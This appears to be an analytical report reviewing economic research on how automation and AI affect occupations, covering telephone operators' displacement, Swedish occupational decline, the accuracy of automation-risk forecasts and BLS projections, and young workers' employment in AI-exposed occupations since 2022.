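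Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the employment loss in routine occupations occurred during economic downturns. Unemployed routine workers who no longer returned to the same kind of routine work account for 18% of the whole decline in routine employment by 2012, or about half of the part due to lower entry from unemployment. The true share may be higher, since the survey doesn't record the last occupation of people outside the labour force, and some of them had probably held routine jobs.

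Until 2007, most unemployed workers who could no longer return to routine jobs found other work. Former office and sales workers moved mainly into professional and managerial jobs. Former manual workers moved mainly into office and sales jobs, which were also in decline, or into low-paid service work. After 2009, other occupations no longer took in enough workers to offset the lost routine jobs, and unemployed routine workers went without a job for longer.

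Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that the groups who left routine work also account for much of the rise in non-employment and in low-wage service work. Automation may not be the main cause, however, because better automation technology alone explains only a fairly small part of these changes in their model.

### What happened to telephone operators

Flow data show that both new entrants and laid-off workers lost out, but not how each group fared years later. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the two groups separately in *Answering the Call of Automation*. In 1920, about 2% of employed American women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, introduced dial telephones and mechanical switches that let callers connect their own calls.

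AT&T switched to dial service one exchange at a time. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, within a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that didn't, all with populations of up to 100,000. The timing wasn't random, because AT&T tended to automate larger and growing cities first. But young women's employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the switch, after adjusting for population. After the switch, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80%.

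To find out what happened to women who were already telephone operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next. Many had married and changed their names, so they used family trees that genealogists had compiled on the website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood, then checked whether the gap differed in cities that had switched to dial telephones.

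Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were:

- 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators
- 4 points less likely to be working at all, or 7 points if they had been over 25
- if still working, 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation

Telephone operators in cities that adopted dial service were in occupations that paid about 5 to 6% less than would otherwise have been expected. In the regression, operators in other cities were 8% ahead of their neighbours, and dial telephones reduced that lead by 5 to 6 points. The article describes this as a 5% fall compared with an 8% gain in other cities, which could be misread as a gap of 13%. The figures are typical pay for each occupation, so they don't capture wage cuts for women who stayed in the same kind of work.

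These averages include many women who would have left anyway. AT&T's internal memos put operator turnover at up to 40% a year, and fewer than half of the women under 26 in the linked sample were working ten years later. Outcomes were worse in a survey of operators who lost their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 US Women's Bureau report on 78 such women in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, and more than a third were in neither group. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

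### The women who would have joined them

Young women who came of age after the change did better. The estimated effect on the share of women aged 16 to 25 in work is almost zero (0.03 percentage points), even though the lost operator jobs had employed 0.66% of the group. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, so it's possible that nothing replaced the lost jobs.

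The occupations that grew provide stronger evidence. Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Together these gains nearly match the loss. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and the average pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 fell by about 2%.

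Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer needed, much like the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, though their data can't rule out a rise or fall of 10%.

The recovery also depended on local conditions. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial telephones. Displacement also seems to have outweighed new demand for their work in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men.

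The labour market adjusted to dial telephones within a few years, but largely by employing women other than the operators who had lost their jobs. The employment rate of each new generation would show almost no harm, even though a thirty-year-old operator could lose the best job she was likely to have.

### Small average losses in Sweden

Telephone operators lost their work unusually quickly. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used records for the whole Swedish population to study slower declines across many occupations. They totaled the 1986–2013 earnings of people who were working in 1985.

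The researchers counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s. They used American government careers handbooks to check whether technology was a likely cause and what forecasters had expected at the time. The labels fit Sweden reasonably well. By the end of the study period, employment in the declining occupations was about 18 to 33% lower than if they had grown at the same rate as other occupations.

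Edin and colleagues compared workers of the same sex, age, education, income and location. Workers whose occupations later declined had similar skills and family backgrounds to those whose occupations did not, which makes it less likely that they would have earned less even without the decline.

| Loss over 1986–2013 | Compared with similar workers | Compared with similar workers in similar occupations and industries |
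|---|---|---|
| Earnings | About 5% | About 2% |
| Employment | About 2% | About 1% |

Over 28 years, losing 5% of earnings means losing about 1.4 years' pay, and losing 2% means losing less than seven months' pay. Workers who had been in the lowest-earning third of their occupation lost more, between 8 and 11%, or roughly two to three years' pay.

Most workers adapted by leaving the shrinking occupation. If an occupation's employment growth was 10% lower, people who worked in it in 1985 were 7 to 9.5% less likely to be working in it in 2013, but their total earnings were only about 1% lower. Unemployment accounts for about a third of the lost employment, and retraining for just under a tenth. Some middle-aged workers also retired slightly earlier.

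The larger losses at the bottom are the opposite of what a simple model predicts. If typists could become cashiers at no cost, the best typists would lose most when demand for typing fell, since few of them would be equally outstanding cashiers, and the worst typists would lose little. Edin and colleagues can reproduce the Swedish pattern only by adding switching costs that are higher for people who would be worse at the new work, or by assuming that some workers lose their jobs and have to search for new ones.

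All these losses are relative to other workers, many of whom probably gained from the same technologies, so the absolute losses were probably smaller. Swedish workers also had strong unions and extensive public retraining, which may have limited their losses. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, but with less precise data.

### Larger losses after losing a job

Losing a job can greatly reduce a worker's earnings. Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, which uses the Current Population Survey's data on displaced workers, finds that these losses are concentrated among people who find new work in a lower-skill occupation. In recessions, such moves are more likely and reduce earnings more. Huckfeldt argues that employers become more selective when many people are looking for work, so some of the unemployed apply for jobs below their previous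 skill level.

Changing occupation may not cause the whole earnings loss. Forsythe (2018) found that displaced workers who moved down to lower-ranked occupations had already been low earners in their old ones. Some of them might have earned less in later years even if they had kept their jobs. Nearly a third of displaced workers moved up. An average for everyone who changes occupation after a layoff therefore includes both people who were ready for a better job and people who had to accept a worse one.

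*Job Displacement and Job Mobility*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, finds that people who go straight from one job to another tend to move to better-paying employers, while people who have been jobless for a long time tend to move to worse-paying ones. A bookkeeper who goes straight into a payroll job may therefore end up at a better-paying employer than one who takes a similar job after a year of unemployment.

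Economists disagree about how much of displaced workers' earnings loss comes from the new employer. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, studied people displaced during the Great Recession and found that losing a high-paying employer played only a minor role. Earnings stayed low mainly because workers' hourly pay dropped when they lost their jobs and recovered slowly, if at all. A measure that records only whether displaced workers have found a new job would miss most of that loss.

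### Why the averages differ

The Swedish result and the results for displaced workers are compatible, because most people in a shrinking occupation never have a costly layoff, and some people in other occupations do. The Swedish comparison therefore depends on how many more layoffs a declining occupation has.

Let $d_1$ be the share of workers in a declining occupation who suffer a costly layoff during their careers, and $d_0$ the share in other occupations. If each layoff costs a fraction $L$ of career earnings, and slower pay growth costs everyone in the declining occupation a fraction $g$, the average extra loss is roughly

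$$(d_1 - d_0)L + g$$

With invented but plausible values of 30% for $d_1$, 20% for $d_0$, 20% for $L$ and 1% for $g$, the average loss is 3%. This is within the Swedish range, even though each laid-off worker loses a fifth of their career earnings. If the decline were so fast that 80% of workers had a costly layoff, the average loss would be 13%.

Timing adds to the difference between a mass layoff and an occupation's decline. A typist who sees typing jobs disappearing may wait two years for a good vacancy elsewhere, while one who loses her job has to start looking immediately, perhaps alongside all her colleagues. Edin and colleagues also point out that a mass layoff can damage a whole local economy, while an occupation's decline is often spread over many places and employers can handle part of it through retirement and reduced hiring.

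If a forecaster assumed that everyone in an exposed occupation would lose as much as a displaced worker, they would overestimate the losses from a slow decline. Using the Swedish average for a wave of layoffs would make the estimate of workers' losses too low.

### Fast declines and broad declines

None of these precedents was both fast and broad, and AI could produce a decline that is both.

| Precedent | Speed | Breadth |
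|---|---|---|
| American routine jobs | About 0.9% a year, relative to population | More than a third of people aged 16 to 75 at the peak |
| Swedish declining occupations | At least 1% a year or so in the matching American occupations | Many occupations |
| Telephone operators | 50 to 80% of young operators' jobs almost overnight in each city | About 2% of young women's jobs in those cities |

Attrition can usually absorb a decline of 1% a year, but not one that halves an occupation in three years. The low losses in Sweden are therefore good evidence about gradual decline but not about a collapse.

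Telephone operators lost their work suddenly, but demand for typists, secretaries and waitresses was growing. Workers who lose jobs to AI may have fewer alternatives, since AI tends to affect similar occupations together. The closest precedents are periods when other jobs were scarce. Former manual workers stopped finding enough other work after 2009, when hiring was weak in every group of occupations. Young women's employment fell after automation in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

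Feigenbaum and Gross are more optimistic, because they expect most automation today to take longer than a city's change to dial, which would give young people time to choose other careers. AT&T did not finish converting its whole network until 1978, more than 75 years after its first experiments. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* attributes the delay partly to how operators handled calls, since nearly every other activity in the business depended on it. Many companies will face similar problems in fitting AI into their work. But AT&T also had to install new equipment in every exchange and a new telephone in every home it served, and generative AI needs far less new equipment.

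Advance notice may not help existing workers much either. Telephone companies usually spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial, but they couldn't shrink the staff through attrition during that time because the exchange needed all its operators until the switch took over. With 40% annual turnover, a two-year hiring freeze would otherwise have cut the number of operators by 64%, enough in many cities to avoid most layoffs. Employers could shrink an occupation through attrition if AI took over its work gradually, but not if AI was too unreliable to replace anyone until it could replace nearly everyone.

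## How earlier predictions of occupational decline turned out

Some predictions about technology and jobs are now old enough to check. Most of the occupations that writers on automation singled out as at risk in the 2010s kept growing, though occupations with high risk scores usually did worse than others. The accuracy of these predictions is hard to judge because few of them included a date or a number.

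### What a fair test needs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that the outlook for radiology jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative. In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Michael Handel found that the number of American radiologists who mainly treat patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019.

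Whether this counts against Hinton's prediction depends on what someone would have expected without it. A common baseline is that past trends continue. If the number of radiologists had kept growing as it did from 2000 to 2016, it would have risen by nearly 5% in those three years. It rose by only 1.6%, so growth slowed, but the number had not begun to collapse. The slowdown is weak evidence for Hinton's prediction, because insurers' payment rules and retirements also affect the number of radiologists.

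Frey and Osborne's scores are harder to test. Their time horizon is loose, running as late as 2033, and they rated whether computers could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them. Employment growth in a high-risk occupation therefore doesn't prove its score wrong, because machines may be able to do the work but cost more than employers want to pay.

An occupation may shrink for reasons that have little to do with computers. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable, and the occupation shrank by 51% between 2008 and 2018. But according to Handel, the Bureau's researchers attribute the fall mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID. Employment is therefore an imperfect test of the scores, though it is a fairer test of the 47% figure when people quote it as a forecast of job losses.

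### Occupations that were supposed to be at risk

Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples. He separated those that only recent AI and robots were likely to affect, such as translators and truck drivers, from those that older computing had already changed, such as ticket agents.

| Occupations | Growth 1999–2009 | Growth 2008–18 | Bureau's projection for 2019–29 |
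|---|---|---|---|
| Affected only by recent AI and robots | 10.4% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Also affected by older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% | −1.8% |
| All US jobs | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.7% |

The occupations that new technology was expected to hurt most grew twice as fast as employment overall between 2008 and 2018. For example, a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a hamburger-making machine in 2012, and some writers thought such machines could cut fast-food employment by 25 to 50% by about 2030. Fast-food employment had instead grown by almost 30% by 2018. Employment of warehouse labourers and others who move goods by hand grew by 27.5%, perhaps because online shopping created more work than robots removed.

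Steep declines happen, but mostly in small occupations. About 80 occupations shrank by more than 45% between 1999 and 2018, and together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of all American jobs in 1999. Handel compares this loss with Frey and Osborne's 47% figure, which he treats as a forecast of jobs lost by 2030. Frey and Osborne never claimed that, so the comparison is mainly evidence against a popular reading of their work.

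Handel's outcome data also end before generative AI. In 2022 he wrote that programs for generating code often failed or needed human corrections. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites an announcement by Spotify that most of its developers now only need to review code that AI has written. Handel's results are good evidence that the writers he tested expected too much too soon, but much weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do the work.

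A 2021 OECD study by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez found a similar pattern outside the United States. It compared employment growth in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019 with earlier estimates of automation risk. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. Countries with more high-risk work at the start of the period also had faster employment growth overall. The risk estimates therefore helped identify which occupations would grow more slowly, but a forecast of falling employment based on them would have been wrong.

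### The Chicago Fed's comparison

In a July 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady and colleagues extended the test to 2024. They used Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Microsoft's "AI applicability" scores, which come from conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Microsoft's researchers had listed the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations, and Broady and colleagues could match 70 of these 80 to a Frey and Osborne probability.

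| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average employment change, 2019–24 | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | 11 |
| Low risk (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 |

Low-risk occupations did better on average, as Frey and Osborne's scores would suggest. But the averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, and a few unusual ones have a lot of influence. Employment of fashion and other models, whom Frey and Osborne rated at 0.98, grew by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk.

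Weighting occupations by size could push the high-risk figure the other way. That group includes forklift drivers and similar operators, an occupation that had about 635,000 jobs in 2019 and grew by 28%, gaining far more jobs than telemarketing lost. The two groups also differ less in the share of occupations that shrank, 58% of high-risk and 50% of low-risk, than in their averages. The 70 occupations come from the two ends of Microsoft's ranking, so they leave out most of the 702 that Frey and Osborne rated.

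The results for Microsoft's scores appear favorable for exposed workers. Employment in the high-applicability occupations grew by 4.05% between 2019 and 2024, to 8.62 million, while it fell by 1.3% in the low-applicability ones. Wages rose by more than a fifth in both groups.

However, nearly all of the gap in employment growth comes from the first year of the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2020, employment fell by 9.5% in low-applicability occupations, many of which are manual or in person, and by 4.2% in high-applicability occupations, which include a lot of office work. From 2020 to 2024, the two groups grew at about the same rate. From 2022 to 2024, the gap reversed, with employment growing by 5.7% in low-applicability occupations and by less than 2% in high-applicability ones.

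Neither starting year gives an undistorted comparison, because the low-applicability occupations were still recovering in 2022. The appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* explains that the government's annual estimates for each occupation draw on three years of surveys, so the 2024 figures partly describe earlier years. Broady and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these changes, and they recommend treating exposure as a sign that work may be reorganised.

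### Exposure scores and unemployment claims

Because an occupation can grow despite layoffs, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used records of unemployment benefits from every US state for 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupation group, state and month, they calculated

$$\text{unemployment risk} = \frac{U}{U+E}$$

where $U$ is the number of people from that group who are receiving benefits and $E$ is the number employed in it. If 2,000 former sales workers are receiving benefits in a state that employs 98,000 sales workers, the risk is 2%.

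This measure often moves differently from employment. Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, for example, unemployment risk tended to rise when the group's share of employment rose, with a correlation of 0.86. Across all groups and states, the correlation was only −0.13. So a test that looks only at employment may say little about unemployment. (Benefit records have their own gaps, since they leave out people who don't qualify, such as graduates looking for a first job.)

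Frank and colleagues then checked how much of the variation in unemployment risk the exposure scores could account for.

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's score alone | 0.1% |
| Best single score (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn) | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.8% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month, without the scores | 57.4% |
| The same information plus all the scores | 75.5% |

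The combination of scores predicted much better than single scores, which did badly. Adding the combination to the other information explained another 18 percentage points of the variation. The improvement remained when the team fitted the model to 90% of the records and used it to predict the other 10%.

But "predicts" here means something closer to filling gaps in a table than forecasting the future, because the hidden records came from the same states, years and occupation groups as the others. Some of the scores also didn't exist for most of the period, and the language-model scores came out years after the unemployment data ended.

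The scores could also have improved the fit simply by distinguishing the occupation groups from one another, even if none of them measured anything about AI. The data cover only about 22 groups, and a dozen scores together can distinguish most of them. Because a group's scores stay the same from year to year, they can help explain why some groups have persistently higher unemployment than others, but not why a group's unemployment rises or falls. Construction workers, for example, probably claim benefits more often than teachers because building projects end and bad weather stops work.

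In the full model, higher Frey and Osborne scores are associated with lower unemployment risk, and so are higher language-model scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were simply causing unemployment in exposed occupations. The direction of each effect is hard to interpret when a model contains many overlapping scores, but these results make it difficult to use the combined scores to warn exposed workers.

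Frank and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they acknowledge that they can't establish cause. Their finding about single scores seems more secure. An occupation group's Frey and Osborne score was, by itself, almost useless for estimating how many of its workers were claiming benefits.

### Offshoring

In the 2000s, many people worried that companies would move office work abroad. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in 2007 that 22% to 29% of American jobs could be moved abroad, either then or within a decade or two. Like Frey and Osborne, he was estimating how many jobs could be lost, not how many would be.

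Total American employment grew from 150.9 million in 2008 to 161.0 million in 2018, and employment changes varied widely among the occupations that companies could send abroad. The table uses Handel's figures.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 426,700 | 250,300 | −41% |
| Software engineers | 909,600 | 1,365,500 | +50% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,252,400 | 2,972,600 | +32% |

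The Bureau considers offshoring the main reason for the continuing decline in computer programmer jobs. But companies could also send much software engineering abroad, and the number of American software engineers grew by far more than the number of programmers fell. Some of this shift may reflect changes in job titles or definitions. Customer service employment kept growing in the United States even though companies moved much of the work abroad.

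To predict which occupations would decline, a forecaster in 2007 who knew exactly which work could move abroad would still have needed to know how fast demand for that work would grow.

### How the official projections work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Unlike an exposure score, these projections include an explicit estimate of demand. The appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* describes the method in six steps:

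1. Project the size of the labour force from population forecasts.
2. Project the growth of the whole economy.
3. Estimate what consumers, businesses, governments and foreign buyers will purchase.
4. Work out how much each industry must produce, including supplies for other industries.
5. Estimate how many workers each industry needs for that output.
6. Divide those workers among occupations.

In simplified form, the last two steps amount to

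$$E_o = \sum_k a_{o,k}\,\frac{Q_k}{q_k}$$

where $Q_k$ is the output of industry $k$, $q_k$ is its output per worker, and $a_{o,k}$ is the share of its workers who are in occupation $o$.

Suppose insurers employ 400,000 people, of whom 10% are claims clerks. Over ten years, output grows by 20% and output per worker by 10%, so insurers employ about 436,000 people. If software reduces the clerks' share to 8%, the number of clerks falls by 13%, from 40,000 to about 35,000, even though total employment in the industry rises by 9%.

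The Bureau's economists adjust the shares when they expect technology to change how industries use an occupation. But the method assumes full employment in the final year, so total jobs roughly follow the projected labour force. Projections made this way therefore could not show AI leaving millions of people unable to find work.

### How accurate they have been

Handel's tables give, for 26 of his 27 occupations, the Bureau's projection for 2008 to 2018, the actual change, and growth in an earlier decade. In a small test, we can compare the Bureau's projections with those of three simple rules by measuring how far each was from the actual growth rate, in percentage points.

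| Forecast for 2008–18 | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau's projection | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Growth continues at its 1999–2009 rate | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| Every occupation grows by 10.1%, the Bureau's projection for all jobs | 18.4 | 13.2 |
| No occupation changes size | 16.2 | 9.5 |

The Bureau had the smallest average error, but its advantage over the past-trends rule comes almost entirely from translators, whose number nearly tripled between 1999 and 2009 and then grew by 49%. Without translators, both methods have an average error of about 14 points. For the median occupation, assuming no change would have been more accurate than either.

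Handel's findings are more favourable, because the Bureau had projected that the occupations together would grow by 7.8% and they grew by 7.5%. But large errors in opposite directions offset each other in that total, and those errors matter a great deal to someone choosing one occupation.

These results can't establish how accurate the Bureau's projections are in general. They cover a few occupations, out of about 800, that people thought machines threatened, and the decade began with a deep recession. The 1999–2009 figures come from a survey that leaves out the self-employed, and they include one year after the projection's starting point.

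The Bureau underestimated the decline in all five of the occupations that shrank by a fifth or more.

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | Bureau's projection for 2008–18 | Actual change 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Surgeons | −8% | +17% | −30% |
| Journalists and news analysts | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −20% |

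All five had already been shrinking. For four of them, the past trend was a much better warning than the official projection. (Handel doubts that robots caused the decline in surgeons.)

Broady and colleagues' figures also allow a rough half-way check of the Bureau's projections for 2019 to 2029. The Bureau projected that telemarketing employment would shrink by 14% over the decade, but it shrank by 51% in five years. The Bureau also projected 20% growth for interpreters and translators, but their employment, excluding the self-employed, had fallen by 9% by 2024. It was too pessimistic about personal financial advisers, an occupation that some people had expected automated advice to threaten. It projected 4% growth over ten years, but their employment grew by 29% in five.

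### What the Bureau now says about AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its newest projections, for 2025 to 2035, in August 2026. The Bureau assumes that technology and productivity will advance at roughly their historical pace. It acknowledges that AI could speed up progress, but says it has no data on how the gains would differ between industries. If productivity rose equally in every industry, its method would project more output and the same employment. The Bureau warns that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

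AI still affects the projections for particular occupations. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, the agency's economists used exposure scores, first Felten's and then those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to research, not to set the projections. They looked for evidence of how employers might use each occupation differently, and they generally adjust a projection only when that evidence is convincing.

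This caution helps avoid false alarms, but it may also delay warnings of real declines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its projected growth for paralegals over several rounds, from 26% for 2008 to 2018 to 10% for 2019 to 2029. The Bureau's *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) gives 1.2% for 2023 to 2033, compared with 5.2% for lawyers, who use many of the same documents.

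In its latest projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects gradual change, with total employment growing by 3.5% over the decade. It projects a 4.0% fall for office and administrative support, close to the 3.9% in the previous round, so another year of rapid progress in AI hardly changed the estimate. Projected growth in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media fell more, from 2.8% to 1.5%, and the Bureau mentions generative AI as a possible limit on demand there.

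The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects better prospects for other exposed groups. It expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%, partly because companies need people to build and use AI, and business and financial occupations to grow by 5.5%. Both figures depend on the Bureau's assumption that technology will progress at its historical pace. If AI took over much more programming or financial analysis than that assumption allows, these projections could be badly wrong.

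The Bureau released a separate classification of occupations by AI exposure alongside the projections. According to TechInformed, the classification combines three estimates of what AI could do with two measures of what people use Claude and Copilot for. It places 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, in the highest category. The categories compare occupations with one another and don't forecast which will shrink.

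## Whether exposed occupations have lost jobs since 2022

Exposed occupations have not lost workers on a large scale since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but fewer people in their early twenties now work in them. This seems to be mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people for these jobs, rather than because of layoffs. Researchers disagree about how much AI contributed to the decline, partly because conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen months before ChatGPT was released.

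### Headcount

The newest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

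The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. If annual growth in white-collar employment is assumed to be just 0.2 percentage points lower after 2019 than before, the gap shrinks by about a third. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the gap.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares industries within the same sector, using Bureau of Labor Statistics records of workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. It finds that since late 2022, industries with more exposed workers have had no larger job losses at existing workplaces than other industries in their sector, and no larger job gains at new workplaces. However, a study it cites, by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, finds about 20% more start-ups in more exposed industries. The comparison of job losses would leave out some of the missing jobs in the Burning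 Glass estimate, because an employer that cancels a planned expansion has no job losses to record.

Unlike those two sources, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) separates workers by age. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 update follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' beta score, as rated by GPT-4.

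The sample shows no economy-wide displacement. Employment grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment moved in opposite directions in more and less exposed occupations.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Two most exposed fifths | Three least exposed fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the age group in November 2022 | 57% | 43% |
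| Change in employment by June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| Contribution to the age group's total | −6 points | +4 points |

Employment in the exposed occupations fell from an index value of 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, it would have risen to 110. The widely quoted 19% is the gap between the two groups, measured as a share of 110, and nearly half of it comes from growth in less exposed work. Older workers show no comparable gap.

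Total employment can still be healthy despite this fall because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore lowers total employment by at most about 0.6% over three and a half years. A change of that size could easily fail to show up in the Yale Budget Lab's index of the occupational mix.

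The gap was also much smaller in national data, at least up to 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll sample with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where, in the survey, young workers' employment grew faster in exposed occupations.

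Part of the difference may arise because the Census Bureau changed its survey weights in 2024 to account for migration. Without the weights, the survey gap is 4.7 points. The ADP clients in the sample are also larger than typical American firms, and young people may have found exposed jobs at smaller or newer firms. The 19% therefore can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) does find a general fall in employment. It uses the Current Population Survey to compare October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months two years later. Dominski and Lee had language models estimate how much of each task AI could do at five stages of development, from older machine learning to agents. For customer service representatives, the estimate rises from about 50% with early chatbots to more than 80% with reasoning models.

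Occupations whose exposure rose more had weaker employment, higher unemployment and shorter working hours. Unemployment rose mostly in the first year and employment fell mostly in the second. The effects were larger for men and for workers under 30 or over 50. The result for workers over 50 is hard to reconcile with the payroll data, where exposed workers in that age group did about as well as others of their age.

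Dominski and Lee acknowledge that the survey isn't designed to represent individual occupations, so they drop those with few respondents. Their comparison also starts in the months around ChatGPT's release. If exposed occupations were already declining by then, the continuing decline would look like an effect of rising exposure.

### Hiring

In the payroll data, hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but hiring fell further in the exposed occupations.

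Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France. Permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic researchers who built an exposure score from Claude use, reached similar conclusions in March 2026 from the Current Population Survey. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. But workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a barely statistically significant fall.

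Job advertisements provide weaker evidence that AI mainly replaces beginners. In the year to June 2026, according to the Burning Glass report, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while the share in other industries barely changed. But researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations declined at similar rates. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior postings should have fallen more than senior ones.

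A fall in hiring can shrink the young workforce quickly even if workers are no more likely to lose their jobs. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25. Each year a quarter of them turn 26 and another 200 leave, so it needs 450 young entrants to stay the same size. If entry falls by 20%, to 360 a year, and the same proportion leave the group as before, the number of young workers falls to 910 after one year and about 833 after three, a drop of 17%.

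Older groups shrink more slowly after the same cut in hiring, because existing staff age into them. A general hiring slowdown would therefore produce part of the age pattern in the payroll data. Such a slowdown could also hit exposed occupations harder, since more of their workers enter at 22 or later, after college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

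Layoffs can fall even while hiring slows. Fewer workers resign when there are fewer vacancies, but most employers would still rather leave a post empty than dismiss someone they have trained. Routine jobs declined this way in earlier decades, mainly because fewer people entered them.

Hiring and separations can also fall together without any loss of jobs. A bookkeeper who moves from one firm to another adds one separation and one hire. If fewer bookkeepers change firms, both counts fall but the number of bookkeepers stays the same. The French results could partly reflect this. A fall in hiring is clear evidence of decline only when headcount falls too.

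### Layoffs and unemployment

California's unemployment insurance records are one of the most direct measures of layoffs. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), the California Policy Lab and the state's employment department sort new claims by the exposure of each claimant's last occupation. Claims from high-, medium- and low-exposure occupations moved roughly in parallel up to May 2026. High-exposure occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, an increase that was not statistically significant.

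Smaller groups fared worse:

- Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were about 16,000.
- Highly exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area filed over 50% more claims after ChatGPT's release, and their claims stayed higher than in the rest of the state, relative to November 2022.
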